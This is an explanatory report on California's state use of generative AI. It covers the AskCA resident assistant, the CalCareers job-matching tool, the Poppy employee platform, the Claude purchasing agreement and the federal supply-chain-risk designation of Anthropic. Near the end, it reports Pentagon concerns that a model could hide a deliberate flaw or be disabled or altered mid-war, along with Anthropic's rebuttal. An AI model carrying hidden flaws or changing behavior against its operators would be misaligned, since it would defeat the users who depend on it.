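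ODI's later review mainly helps future users. Staff might notice the missing city registration and correct it within days, but the woman in Fresno may already have started selling. ODI also promises never to connect testers' personal details to their comments. This protects their privacy but would make it hard to warn a tester who had received bad advice.

### The early tests and the outside evaluators

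Before the September announcement, ODI researched and tested the prototype with more than 140 fire recovery leaders and survivors from Altadena, a dozen job seekers at a CalHR job fair, and more than 100 general users. The governor's office did not say how many of the Altadena participants used the assistant and how many only described what they had needed after the fires.

Groups of this size are good for finding out whether people understand the answers, what they ask about and where they get stuck. The fire survivors were an especially good choice because they had recently been through the process that AskCA is supposed to simplify. But people who don't know the rules can't reliably judge whether an answer is correct, so a tester may be happy with a clear, friendly reply that leaves out a permit.

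The tests also involved too few people to rule out an error rate that would matter at scale. If 100 testers each asked one question and an expert found no mistakes in the replies, a true error rate of up to about 3 percent would still be plausible. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>, where *p* is the true error rate, and it falls below 5 percent only when *p* is above roughly 3 percent. With a dozen job seekers, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 22 percent. The state has published no error counts, so the public cannot conclude even this much from the tests.

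Two outside groups are supposed to provide better evidence: Stanford's RegLab, which studies how governments use AI, and U.S. Digital Response, a nonprofit that lends technical experts to public agencies. They joined through the state's Innovation Council and its Emerging Technology Accelerator, which a later section covers. The governor's office says they help "measure performance and improve the tool's effectiveness," but doesn't name any measures. By early December, neither group seemed to have published results for AskCA.

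ODI also says it tests for bias and accessibility, but it doesn't describe the tests. It says it works with independent partners on quality, fairness and safety. Their independence is a little unclear, because an organization that helps improve a product has some stake in how well the product does.

A useful evaluation would start with several hundred realistic questions and have experts in each department agree on the correct answers. It would count omissions as well as false statements, repeat the questions in Spanish, and compare AskCA with an ordinary search of state websites. The comparison matters because residents already get wrong or incomplete answers by searching on their own. An assistant that is wrong 3 percent of the time might be much better or worse than the website it replaces.

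### What other government assistants have shown

California has already released one chatbot that failed an outside test. In May 2025 the California Governor's Office (2025) invited residents to try an assistant from Cal Fire, the state's fire protection agency, that was meant to give fire prevention advice and near-real-time emergency information. The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025) reports that when CalMatters reporters tried the assistant, it did not accurately describe how far firefighters had contained a fire, could not tell users about evacuation orders, and was unreliable even on what to pack for an evacuation. Cal Fire said the project was independent of Newsom's 2023 order.

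AskCA's real-time search of county sources could find an evacuation order that the Cal Fire chatbot had no access to, provided the county has posted it where the search can reach it. The chatbot's failure on supplies is more worrying for AskCA because a packing list hardly changes from month to month, so fresher data would not have helped.

AskCA is advertised for recovery after a disaster, but a resident who can see smoke may also ask it about evacuation. ODI should test emergency questions too, and have the assistant send people straight to the county's alerts.

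Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told CalMatters that evaluation should be "part of the standard expectation" when a government pilots a system like Cal Fire's chatbot. Ho directs RegLab, which is helping to assess AskCA. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, which he wrote with Magesh, Martin and colleagues, notes that old benefits systems strain just when demand is highest. That supports the case for an assistant after a fire, when thousands of people need help in the same week. But the study also stresses that timeliness and accuracy are both essential in benefits work.

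The think tank R Street Institute drew a more skeptical conclusion from Cal Fire's trouble. Its *Cal Fire's 'innovation theater' creates a chatbot safety risk* argues that simpler technology would have worked better: automatic updates for containment figures, a database connection to the counties for evacuation orders, and a page of approved answers for supplies.

This objection is persuasive for common questions with one correct answer, but weaker for AskCA's main purpose, because no agency can write an approved page for every combination of lost job, burned house and new business. A mixed design could handle both kinds of question. Claude would interpret the question and find the relevant agencies, and AskCA would display their approved wording for fees, deadlines and eligibility. The answers would sound less conversational, but Claude would have fewer chances to misstate a rule.

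Figures from Nebraska are more encouraging. StateScoop reports that a pilot at the state's motor vehicle department produced more than 3,400 referrals to online services and reduced calls by 20 percent in some areas. Fewer calls can free employees for harder cases, but they don't show that residents received correct answers, since some may have given up or acted on bad advice. Nebraska's tool also only had to handle one department's limited set of transactions, while AskCA has to choose among hundreds of agencies and programs.

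Maricopa County in Arizona and Washington, D.C. are connecting assistants to mapping systems to answer questions about a particular location. California could use something similar for the woman in Fresno, whose obligations depend on which side of a city boundary she lives on.

These tools mostly direct people to services. Jeffery Marino, ODI's director, wants AskCA to become what he calls a "service-integrated tool" that would simplify logins and combine departments' services. The present version explains what to do and supplies links. If it later fills in or submits applications, it will save people more time, but its errors could then end up in official records.

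### What the state keeps from a conversation

People who ask for help after a fire or a layoff often reveal personal circumstances, even if the California Office of Data and Innovation (ODI) asks them to leave out names. Testers also have to prove that they are adults living in California. ODI's *We could not verify your identity* says they can do this with the federal sign-in service Login.gov, with a mobile driver's license, or by entering their details directly.

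How long the state keeps information depends on which part of the project a person uses:

| Information | How long the state keeps it |
|---|---|
| Conversations with AskCA | 60 days, after which ODI deletes or anonymizes them |
| Testers' opinions and session recordings | Up to two years |
| Resumes in the CalCareers tool | Not stored on the website |

The first row comes from the California Office of Data and Innovation (ODI)'s *Privacy policy* (2026) and the second from its *Research participant rights*. Testers can leave at any time without losing access to state services, and they can ask ODI to show, correct or delete their data. ODI promises to respond to a deletion request within 15 days, unless the law requires it to keep the information.

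ODI does not use conversations to train the model, and it stores the data in the United States. Its automated removal of personal details is a weaker protection, because a story can identify someone without a name or an address. For example, a filter for emails would catch nothing in "I ran the only piano repair shop in my town, and it burned down." The policy also leaves some doubt about how personal details are handled during the first 60 days. ODI removes them before saving anything for "long-term review," but it deletes or anonymizes the chat record only when the 60 days end.

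The California Office of Data and Innovation's full policy lets it share data with contractors, service providers and other state or local agencies that support or oversee its programs, although the short version on its website tells visitors that it "will not share or sell your data." The full policy also lets the office share personal information with other government agencies "for general law enforcement purposes," and does not limit this to agencies in California. An immigrant who is unsure about a benefit, or a shop owner behind on taxes, could reasonably decide not to ask AskCA for help.

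In the conditions of use, ODI states that it doesn't share information with organizations outside state government unless the law requires it. That is hard to reconcile with a policy that took effect the same day and allows sharing with contractors and local agencies. ODI could easily fix the conflict, and should do so before it opens AskCA to people who haven't volunteered for a test.

### Languages and people who are offline

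AskCA answers in English and Spanish, while the state announced the Cal Fire chatbot as available in 70 languages. AskCA's two languages leave out many Californians, including those who mainly read Chinese, Vietnamese, Tagalog or Korean. Language models can write in all of these, so the limit may reflect how many languages ODI's staff can check. If so, the limit is defensible for a prototype, because an error in a language no one on the team reads could go unnoticed for months. It would be much harder to defend in a finished service presented as the single entry point to state government.

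Spoken questions should help people who find typing difficult, but not people without a phone or an internet connection, who after a fire may include some who normally have both. The testers won't reveal much about this group either, because every volunteer has found the website, signed up and passed an identity check. The pilot will probably overrepresent people who are comfortable online.

The state's partnership with 211, a telephone service that refers callers to local help, could fill part of the gap. The announcement doesn't explain what 211 will do. The service could supply its listings of local services to AskCA, or its staff could use the assistant while talking to callers. The second arrangement would reach people who are offline and put a person between Claude's answer and the resident, much as the tax department does in its call center.

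### Matching resumes to state jobs

CalHR was the first department to use AskCA's technology in a live public service. Its Skills Matching tool on CalCareers, the state's job website, was due on September 30, 2026. Newsom announced it on October 19, but people were already using it after a quiet early release. The state did not give the date of that release, so the tool may well have met its deadline.

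California sorts its jobs into standard classifications with titles that often confuse newcomers. Go Government's *Job Titles and Classifications in the State of California* explains that the state designed them for consistency across departments, so they may not match how applicants think about careers. For example, a project manager from a private company may not know which title to search for.

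To use the tool, a job seeker uploads a resume or enters other information. GenAI analyzes their skills and experience and suggests job classifications that fit. Job seekers don't need a CalCareers account. MyNewsLA's *CalCareers Develops AI for Job Seekers* (2026) reports about 21,500 clicks from people exploring the tool and nearly 8,000 submissions.

The tool suggests job classifications, which are categories of work, so the applicant must still find a vacancy within one. That is less than Newsom claimed when he said that the state was "taking the search out of finding a state job." The tool helps with the first of the three steps that CalCareers lists for getting a state job (search, assessment and application). Most recruitments should take 90 days, according to Abridged's *California recruits thousands of state workers a year* (2026), so hardly anyone could have gone from a suggestion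 to a job by the October announcement.

The submissions show demand, since eight thousand people in a few weeks is a lot for a state that hires about 20,000 workers a year. In *Newsom Launches AI Tool to Match Californians' Skills With State Jobs* (2026), a Newsroom America report from the governor's announcement, Marino says that AskCA's framework is "delivering results," but the report's only results for the matching tool are counts of clicks and submissions. CalHR would need to find out how many users applied for a suggested classification and how many met its minimum qualifications.

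Another hiring reform makes the tool's accuracy more important. CalHR's new Accelerated Hiring Guide lets departments wait to check minimum qualifications until they have chosen whom to interview, which CalHR estimates will cut screening time by 80 to 85 percent. But if the tool steers someone toward a classification they don't qualify for, that person might now apply and be chosen for an interview before anyone notices.

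Any software that reads resumes can be biased. This tool carries less risk than one that ranks applicants for an employer, because it advises job seekers and rejects nobody. But it could still steer two equally experienced applicants toward different jobs because one has a foreign degree, a gap for child care or a name that the model associates with a certain kind of work. If one applicant sees mostly clerical jobs and the other mostly analyst jobs, the difference could affect their pay for years, and neither would know because each sees only one list.

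The privacy design makes such a pattern harder to find. According to the governor's office, the website does not save resumes or conversations, and every use starts a new session. That is reassuring for job seekers, whose resumes usually contain the names, addresses and emails that AskCA asks people to leave out. But it also prevents CalHR from comparing the suggestions that different groups received in real cases.

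CalHR could test for bias without keeping anyone's resume. It could write several hundred artificial resumes, make copies that differ only in a name, a school or an employment gap, and compare the classifications and salary ranges the tool suggests for each pair. It would have to run every pair several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. The state has published no such test of the tool.

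Job seekers who would rather ask a person can visit CalHR's job center in Sacramento, where an employee helps people navigate the website. The center is open for five hours on Tuesdays.

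## Poppy and Claude: AI assistants for state employees

Paragraph 4(a) of the order gave GovOps and its four departments until July 28, 2026, to help state employees get access to "vetted" GenAI tools for general use, with privacy and security safeguards. On June 29, Newsom announced an agreement that lets any state department buy Anthropic's Claude at half price. On July 1, CDT opened Poppy, an assistant its own staff had built, to departments across the state.

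The plans for a state AI assistant and for central GenAI contracts both predate N-5-26. In its July 2025 notice on buying GenAI, the California Department of Technology wrote that it was exploring a "State Digital Assistant" and central contracts with GenAI companies. It began testing Poppy that September, six months before Newsom signed N-5-26, and it credits the project to the 2023 order. The central contracts carry out a different order, N-30-25, on government efficiency, according to the department's *New Statewide IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contracts* (2026). The Next Web (2026) therefore overstates the role of N-5-26 by calling the Anthropic agreement the first major deal to come out of it. N-5-26 mainly added a deadline, which the state met.

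### How Poppy works

Poppy gives employees one place to use language models from several companies. The California Department of Technology (CDT) did not train its own model. An employee signs in through a browser, chooses a model, and types a question or adds a document. Poppy checks the text for sensitive data and passes it to the model, and the answer appears on the same screen. Before the statewide opening, CDT's *Poppy* reported 10 models on the platform, including Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and Amazon's Nova.

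A platform like this needs a gateway, a program that converts each request into the format a particular company's model requires. The California Department of Technology (CDT) seems to use an open-source gateway called LiteLLM, because a sample prompt in its *Meet Poppy* mentions it. With a gateway, CDT can add or retire a model without changing much of what employees see. Programmers can connect their department's software to Poppy, and anyone can send one question to several models and compare the answers side by side.

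Poppy's web searches focus on ca.gov sites and public datasets. StateScoop's *Only California state employees can use Poppy, a new AI assistant*, written during the pilot, reported that ca.gov was Poppy's only source. By July 2026, Poppy could also search the open internet if an employee asked.

The focus on ca.gov helps with questions about state rules, since a general search might bring up Nevada's rule or a consultant's summary. But the model also draws on what it learned in training, so an answer about travel expenses might come from a current ca.gov page, an old handbook in the training data, or both. Employees can only tell which by opening the source.

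Some pilot users complained that Poppy couldn't do things outside the state's own systems. Johnathan Porat, CDT's chief technology officer, told StateScoop that many people were also asking it questions "that might be better fit for a search engine."

### Where an employee's words go

The California Department of Technology (CDT) has described Poppy's privacy in three ways that don't agree. Officials told StateScoop that queries, documents and responses never leave the state's trusted environment. According to CDT's service page, Poppy sends "the minimal data required for a query" to the model, and the provider's contract forbids it to keep the data or train on it. But under CDT's *Terms of Service for Poppy* (2025), which apply to every subscribing department, "CDT or LLM provider" may access, use and retain prompts and answers to run and support the service.

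The first two descriptions are consistent if the "trusted environment" includes cloud accounts that CDT controls by contract. CDT already buys cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and cloud companies often offer other companies' models as well as their own. The third description is harder to explain, but CDT may have written broad terms in 2025 and then negotiated stricter ones with the model companies. If so, CDT should correct the 2025 terms, because departments reading them will find no promise that the model company deletes anything.

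CDT keeps prompts and answers for 90 days, and security logs for longer. It promises not to train models on them. The terms also let CDT decide, "in CDT's sole discretion," whether to release prompts when someone makes a valid public records request. If an employee asks Poppy how to word a letter to a contractor, the contractor may one day read the question.

Employees may not enter criminal justice records, payment card data, federal tax information, protected health information or anything else that identifies a person. Poppy also has a filter. Shera Mui, a deputy director at CDT, told StateScoop that if a prompt contains a Social Security number, the employee sees a message that the data isn't allowed. CDT says its controls sometimes block harmless text and miss text they should block.

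This ban rules out using Poppy for much of the state's work. A caseworker can ask about the general rules for an appeal but can't paste in the appeal itself. Some of the uses CDT recommends also come close to breaking the ban. It suggests that personnel staff use Poppy for succession planning and onboarding documents, which are usually about particular people. A filter that detects Social Security numbers is unlikely to detect a description that identifies someone, such as "the only geologist in our Redding office, who retires in June."

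Poppy is low-risk only as long as employees keep confidential details out of it, yet departments that subscribe don't have to fill in a GenAI risk assessment. Skipping the assessment is reasonable for the software itself, because CDT can check the platform once for everyone. But departments also use the form to record what they plan to do with the tool, and CDT can't know that for dozens of departments.

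### Poppy's users and prices

The Poppy pilot ran from September 29, 2025, to June 30, 2026. According to the California Department of Technology's *Poppy Pilot*, the pilot was free to state entities, and each could sign up as many as 100 users.

The published counts of users differ. StateScoop reported more than 2,600 in 66 departments while the pilot was still running. The California Department of Technology (CDT)'s GenAI website, also before the statewide opening, listed more than 2,800 employees in 67 departments who had "provided input." CDT's *Poppy* (2026), published on the day of the opening, reported more than 2,700 employees in more than 70 departments in the pilot. Some of the variation may be real, because departments could add and remove people. The website's figure may also include employees who gave input but were not regular users.

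By any of these counts, the average department had about 40 users, well under the limit of 100. CDT also admitted people only as capacity allowed, so the numbers don't show how many employees wanted access. The number of departments that stayed once they had to pay would be a better measure of demand, but CDT does not seem to have published a count since July.

The standard price is $8 per user per month. A department can instead pay a flat rate of $7,500 to $50,000 a month for a pool of usage that all its authorized employees share. The lowest flat rate becomes cheaper than individual subscriptions at 938 users, as long as they stay within the pool. The California Department of Technology's *Poppy* (2026) price notice describes the charge for exceeding the pool as 2.79 percent "applied to AI compute costs," but it is unclear whether a department pays only that percentage or the extra computing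 costs as well. A department with heavy users should find out before choosing a flat rate, since paying both could make the extra charge many times larger.

If an hour of an employee's time costs the state $50, the $8 monthly subscription pays for itself by saving ten minutes a month. Mistakes matter much more than the price, because an answer that takes someone four hours to correct costs $200 in staff time, about as much as two years of access.

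Since September 2, 2026, departments have also been able to order a separate copy of Poppy, called a dedicated environment. The California Department of Technology's *Poppy Dedicated Environments Now Available* (2026) recommends it for departments that want to choose their own models, contain their data more tightly or connect Poppy to their own systems. CDT thinks most departments should stay with the shared version. Prices for a dedicated environment start at $7,500, and each department pays for all its AI usage plus a 2.79 percent fee. Tighter containment might eventually allow departments to use Poppy with confidential records, but CDT did not lift its ban on using Poppy with such records when it announced the dedicated environments.

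### What the state agreed with Anthropic

The second route is for departments to buy Claude. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership, providing Anthropic tools to state agencies* (2026) describes a 50 percent discount for departments, free training, and technical help from Anthropic's developers, including advice on fitting Claude into a department's work. Cities and counties get the same offer. The announcement doesn't give the price before the discount, so it can't be used to compare the cost of Claude with that of Poppy.

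Some departments were already using Claude. The Department of Motor Vehicles uses it to improve customer service and shorten waits, and the Department of Health Care Services uses it internally to help run Medicaid. CDT and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services use Claude Security and Claude Code to scan the state's software for flaws, sort them by urgency and fix them. The state has also used Claude in Engaged California, its online forum for public deliberation, and in developing Poppy.

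Neither the governor's office nor CDT gave results for any of these. The Department of Motor Vehicles could publish waiting times from before and after the change. The security work should be even easier to assess, because CDT could publish how many of the reported flaws were real and how quickly it fixed them, without naming the systems.

Claude is already available inside Poppy, but departments may still have reasons to buy it separately. Poppy's terms forbid employees from using it to "probe, scan, or test the vulnerability of systems," which is roughly what CDT and the emergency services office do with Claude. A separate purchase also includes training and technical help from Anthropic, while Poppy's users have a guide and CDT's service desk.

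| | Poppy | Claude through the state's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Ten before the statewide opening, from several companies | Claude |
| Price | $8 per user per month, or a flat rate from $7,500 a month | 50 percent discount |
| Risk form | None | Short or full form for departments under the governor |
| Help for users | User guide and CDT's service desk | Training and technical help from Anthropic |

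### How a department buys Claude

Departments buy Claude through SITeS, a set of contracts that CDT has negotiated in advance and offers through an online portal. Claude was the first AI product for office work on it. The California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process* sets out the steps for a department under the governor:

1. The department reads the contract and its user instructions, and makes sure the purchase meets the state's ordinary rules.
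2. It fills in a risk form. For a low-risk use, it can choose the short form or the full one.
3. If the risk is low, it keeps the form in its own files and can go ahead.
4. If the risk is moderate or high, it sends the full form to CDT and waits for a review. CDT may ask for a consultation on a moderate risk and must hold one on a high risk.
5. It sends CDT an order form.

Under the state's general rule, CDT receives every risk assessment. In Step 3, however, CDT tells departments not to send it the form for low-risk purchases through SITeS. CDT receives the orders, so it will still know who bought Claude, but not what they said they would use it for. If a department wrongly rates a use as low-risk, nobody outside the department is likely to notice unless an auditor asks for the file. The rule for moderate risks is also looser, because CDT can decide to skip the consultation that the state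 manual requires.

CDT designed the SITeS contracts for low-risk office work such as drafting, summarizing and scheduling. The Medicaid work that the governor's office used to advertise the agreement is probably not low-risk, because it may well involve medical records, which count as high-risk on the state's form. A department that starts with memos and later moves on to case files would then have to complete the full assessment.

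Cities, counties and state bodies outside the governor's control have fewer steps to follow. CDT only "encouraged" them to assess the risks before they buy. A small city can therefore buy at the state's price without the precautions that state departments must take, although it may have less technical expertise than any of them.

### What the Budget Act of 2025 requires

Newsom's order required GovOps to provide access "in accordance with procedures specified in the Budget Act of 2025," but didn't name a section. The index of the California Legislature's *Budget Act of 2025* (2025) lists two that could apply. Section 11.25 is the most obvious candidate because of its title, "Artificial Intelligence Projects in State Departments." Section 11.10 covers software licenses that several agencies can use, which describes the Claude agreement well.

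The California Department of Finance's *Budget Letter 25-15* (2025) explains how Section 11.10 works. The department that arranges the license must write a business proposal that counts the existing licenses, projects the number of users over the life of the agreement, compares the costs and benefits with those of the alternatives, and shows which departments will pay and from what funds. If the agreement is worth $1 million or more in total, commits state money, and has not already had the Legislature's approval, the Department of Finance must approve the proposal and notify the Legislature before anyone signs. This applies even if the state expects to save money. For smaller agreements, the department arranging the license approves its own proposal.

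If a department skips the notice and lawmakers later decide they should have heard about the agreement, the agreement and its funding "will be at risk."

Whether the Claude agreement had to go through this process depends on its terms. If the state promised to buy a minimum amount, the agreement commits money, and the rule probably applies once the total reaches $1 million. If it only sets a price and lets each department decide whether to buy, CDT could argue that it commits no money. That reading would make the rule easy to avoid, because dozens of departments could together spend far more than $1 million under a contract the Legislature never saw.

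The administration's announcements of the agreement mention no Section 11.10 proposal and no notice to lawmakers. If there was a proposal, publishing it would answer several of the open questions about price, expected use and alternatives, including why a department should buy Claude when it could subscribe to Poppy. It would also partly address the complaint California State Assembly staff had made two months earlier that lawmakers find out about CDT's work too late to help.

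CDT sought funding for Poppy through the more ordinary budget process. Industry Insider's *CDT's AI Assistant, Poppy, Goes Mainstream* reports that CDT asked the Legislature for $1 million to expand Poppy and, in September, encouraged departments to include it in their own budget requests for the next fiscal year.

### Do assistants like these save time?

The California Department of Technology has published no measurements from Poppy's nine-month pilot. On the day of the opening, the department wrote that users had "reported time savings on high-volume tasks," but gave no figure. Its GenAI website quotes three employees. One, at the State Water Resources Control Board, expects Poppy to save "hundreds of hours" in reviewing code. Another is excited about Poppy's potential for filling in forms. Only the third, who used it to research a federal law, describes time already saved.

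Government employees elsewhere have estimated how much time AI assistants save them. Pennsylvania gave ChatGPT to 175 employees in 14 agencies for about a year, and they estimated that it saved them an average of 95 minutes on each day they used it, according to the state's 2025 report on the pilot. In late 2024 the United Kingdom's Government Digital Service ran a three-month trial of Microsoft's Copilot with 20,000 civil servants, who estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day.

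These figures are weak evidence because employees have to guess how long a task would have taken without the tool. They can easily remember that a draft appeared in ten seconds and forget the fifteen minutes they spent correcting it. People who volunteer for a trial also tend to be keen on the tool, and may want to keep their license.

Even an accurate figure for time saved is weak evidence of how much more work gets done. Twenty-six minutes might be saved a minute or two at a time, too scattered to be useful, or the employee might use them to revise a memo that was already good enough.

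In another British trial, users' estimates of the time they saved did not always match their measured performance. The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 Copilot licenses in late 2024, asked users to keep diaries, and had people do set tasks with and without the tool. Copilot users summarized reports and wrote emails faster and better, although they saved very little time on emails. They made slides faster, but the slides were worse. They analyzed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately than colleagues without Copilot, even though users' diaries had recorded time savings on data analysis. Few people took part in the observed tasks, so the individual results are uncertain. Overall, the department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made it more productive.

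In 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions published a better-designed survey, which compared employees who had Copilot licenses with similar employees who didn't. It estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day. With a comparison group, nobody had to imagine working without the tool, but both groups were still estimating their own time.

The best-known demonstration of the problem is a 2025 study in which the research group METR had 16 experienced developers complete 246 programming tasks and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterward the developers believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. AI models have improved so much since then that the slowdown is a poor guide to how Claude or GPT affects a programmer's speed now. The misjudgment is still relevant because a better model doesn't make people better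 at estimating their own time.

The same improvement means Poppy may well save more time than Copilot did in 2024. The only saving California has measured, 1.5 percent at the tax call center, would be about seven minutes in an eight-hour day, while Pennsylvania's 95 minutes would be about a fifth of the day. Both figures could be right, because looking up tax rules during a call is a narrower job than general office work, but it would be unwise to plan a budget around the larger one.

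CDT could cheaply test whether Poppy helps employees complete more work without lowering its quality. When more employees want Poppy than a department will pay for, the department could assign subscriptions by lottery, so that the employees with and without Poppy are similar at the start. After three months, it could compare how many purchase orders or letters each group completed and how many a supervisor sent back. The count of returned work would show whether any gain in speed came with a drop in quality. CDT's free trial for new departments is too small and too short for this test, since it allows 20 users and lasts 30 days.

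### Jobs and the unions

Time savings also make employees nervous. If Poppy lets nine people do the work of ten, the state can assign the tenth to clear a backlog or eliminate the job. In *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026), its July announcement of the Claude agreement, the California Department of Technology promised that AI will "support and not replace" public employees, and Newsom said much the same.

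The promise is easier to keep if it covers only layoffs. The state could still shrink its workforce considerably by leaving jobs empty when people retire. The Budget Act of 2025 has a section titled "Vacant Position Elimination." Employees who don't lose their jobs to Claude might still end up with fewer colleagues and more work. Neither Newsom nor CDT promised in the announcements that departments would keep vacant positions that AI had made less necessary.

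Many departments have more work than they can handle, which supports the state's position. At the tax call center, for example, faster work would mostly mean shorter waits. The evidence so far also suggests that the savings are too small and scattered for the state to cut many jobs. Newsom has acknowledged the wider worry. In May 2026, StateScoop reports, he ordered state agencies to study layoffs, hiring changes and skills gaps caused by AI and, within 180 days, to recommend changes to the state's law on layoff notices.

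In its July 2025 notice, CDT told departments to make sure they had met any duty to notify unions or bargain with them before they started using GenAI tools. A department that subscribes to Poppy still has any such duty, but it doesn't fill in the risk form, so it misses the reminder in the form's labor relations step.

State employees helped shape Poppy. More than 20 departments contributed while CDT was building it, and thousands of employees tried it. But chief information officers chose the pilot participants, who were there to assess whether the tool worked and couldn't bargain over how supervisors might use it to set workloads. CDT could avoid repeating the dispute with SEIU Local 1000 over the 2024 pilots by meeting with the unions before departments start making Poppy part of job duties.

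### Errors in official work

CDT warns that Poppy "can be confidently wrong," that slightly rewording a question can change the answer, and that Poppy may guess what an employee meant without asking. CDT tells users to check everything Poppy produces before relying on it. Under the terms, CDT isn't liable for mistakes in the answers, and the department using Poppy must arrange for a person to review them where necessary.

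This makes sense for a draft that an expert will read closely. It works less well for another use that CDT suggests, giving customer service employees "instant answers to program or service policy questions." An employee with a resident on the phone has little time to read the source. If the answer is wrong, the resident hears it from a state employee and has no reason to suspect that software was involved. AskCA at least carries a warning to double-check its answers.

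Comparing models side by side can help employees catch errors. If Claude and Gemini give different deadlines for the same permit, the employee knows to look up the correct one. But agreement doesn't prove much, because both may have found the same outdated ca.gov page.

Checking also takes some of the time Poppy saves. An employee who checks every sentence of a summary against a 40-page report may save no time at all. Skipping the check saves a lot of time until an error causes a problem. Departments could make this easier by deciding in advance which work needs a full check. A small error does little harm in a summary that an analyst uses to decide whether to read a report, but it can do much more harm in a briefing for the governor.

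### Relying on one supplier

By late 2026 Claude was answering residents in AskCA, helping to run Engaged California, drafting answers in the tax call center and scanning the state's code. Anthropic's discount will probably increase the state's use of Claude. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives California Government a Discount on Claude* reports that Chris Given, the state's chief information officer, told Politico that "a lot of departments are going to switch their usage to this contract" and that this was the intention.

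Depending on one company carries risks. Anthropic could end the discount once departments have built their work around Claude. An outage could stop several services on the same day. A weakness in the model, such as consistent errors on one kind of eligibility rule, could affect both the advice residents get from AskCA and the drafts employees use to check it. The federal government could also act against the company, as the Pentagon did in early 2026 with the designation discussed in the next section.

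Poppy is the state's best protection if Claude becomes too expensive or stops working, because an employee could switch to GPT or Gemini in seconds without the department having to negotiate a new contract. SITeS is also meant to include companies besides Anthropic. When the California Department of Technology invited companies to negotiate these contracts, it allowed for more than one supplier.

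Switching models is easy in Poppy because an employee reads each answer and can adjust, but it is much harder in a service like AskCA. ODI has tested AskCA with Claude, and another model would follow the same instructions a little differently, so ODI would have to repeat the tests before it could trust the answers. Anthropic's free help also makes a later switch harder, since its developers will design a department's work around what Claude does well and its trainers will teach people to use Claude.

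Poppy depends on the model companies. Under its terms, CDT may suspend the service if a model provider prohibits its use, and it owes departments nothing for the interruption. Because Poppy uses several providers, employees would probably lose one model out of ten. A department that chooses to offer only one model in its separate copy of Poppy would have no other model to fall back on.

Concentrating on one supplier gets the state a lower price, gives its security staff fewer products to learn, and means that employees who move between departments already know the tool. For drafting and summarizing, these advantages probably outweigh the risk, because Poppy can substitute. The case for a backup is stronger for services that residents use directly. ODI could run AskCA's test questions through a second model every few months to learn before an emergency how much worse the answers would be.

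## The security chief's review of federal supply chain risk designations

By the summer of 2026, California was using Claude in several services while Anthropic was in court over a federal finding that its products endangered national security. Newsom wrote paragraph 2 of the order for this kind of conflict. It makes the CISO, whose usual work is protecting the state's systems, responsible for judging a federal supply chain risk designation.

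The order requires DGS and CDT to issue guidance that keeps it easy for departments to buy from the company only if the CISO finds the designation "improper." If the CISO finds it proper, the order requires no further action. It doesn't tell departments to stop buying from the company or tell the CISO to warn them, so the review can't leave the company formally worse off.

The order doesn't define "improper," give the company a hearing, or require the CISO to publish a finding or the reasons for it. DLA Piper calls the review an ongoing obligation, but the order sets no deadline, so the CISO could still be reviewing a designation long after it has driven customers away.

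Federal law requires more of the officials who make these designations. Under one of the two statutes the Pentagon used against Anthropic, an agency head must find in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The supplier normally gets a chance to respond first. California can justify a less demanding procedure because the CISO's finding doesn't take a contract away from anyone. Keeping the reasons private is harder to justify, since a department that relies on the finding should know what the CISO checked.

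### The contract dispute

The dispute behind paragraph 2 began as a negotiation over contract terms. The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the facts both sides agreed on.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can choose and attack a target without a person deciding.

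In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform, and asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough, because AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

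Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon objected to a private company setting limits on military operations beyond those in the law.

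At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He said he would otherwise designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

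Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3. Akin notes that the government had historically reserved this label for entities linked to adversarial nations and had never applied it to an American company.

### The Pentagon's reasons and Anthropic's answers

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. He argued mainly that the company's terms would give it an "operational veto." He later added that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. He also reported that, during an active military operation, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about how the military was using Claude.

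Michael's other concerns were about the technology. The Pentagon can't fully inspect a model like Claude, so it might not notice a hidden bias or a deliberate flaw. He wrote that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behavior during a war, and that the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" made this risk worse.

The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes the government's case more persuasively in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. If software won't carry out a commander's order in battle, the commander has the same problem whether the supplier's motive was malice or principle.

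Anthropic replied that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before approving it. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions on military users, who had agreed to them only by contract. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

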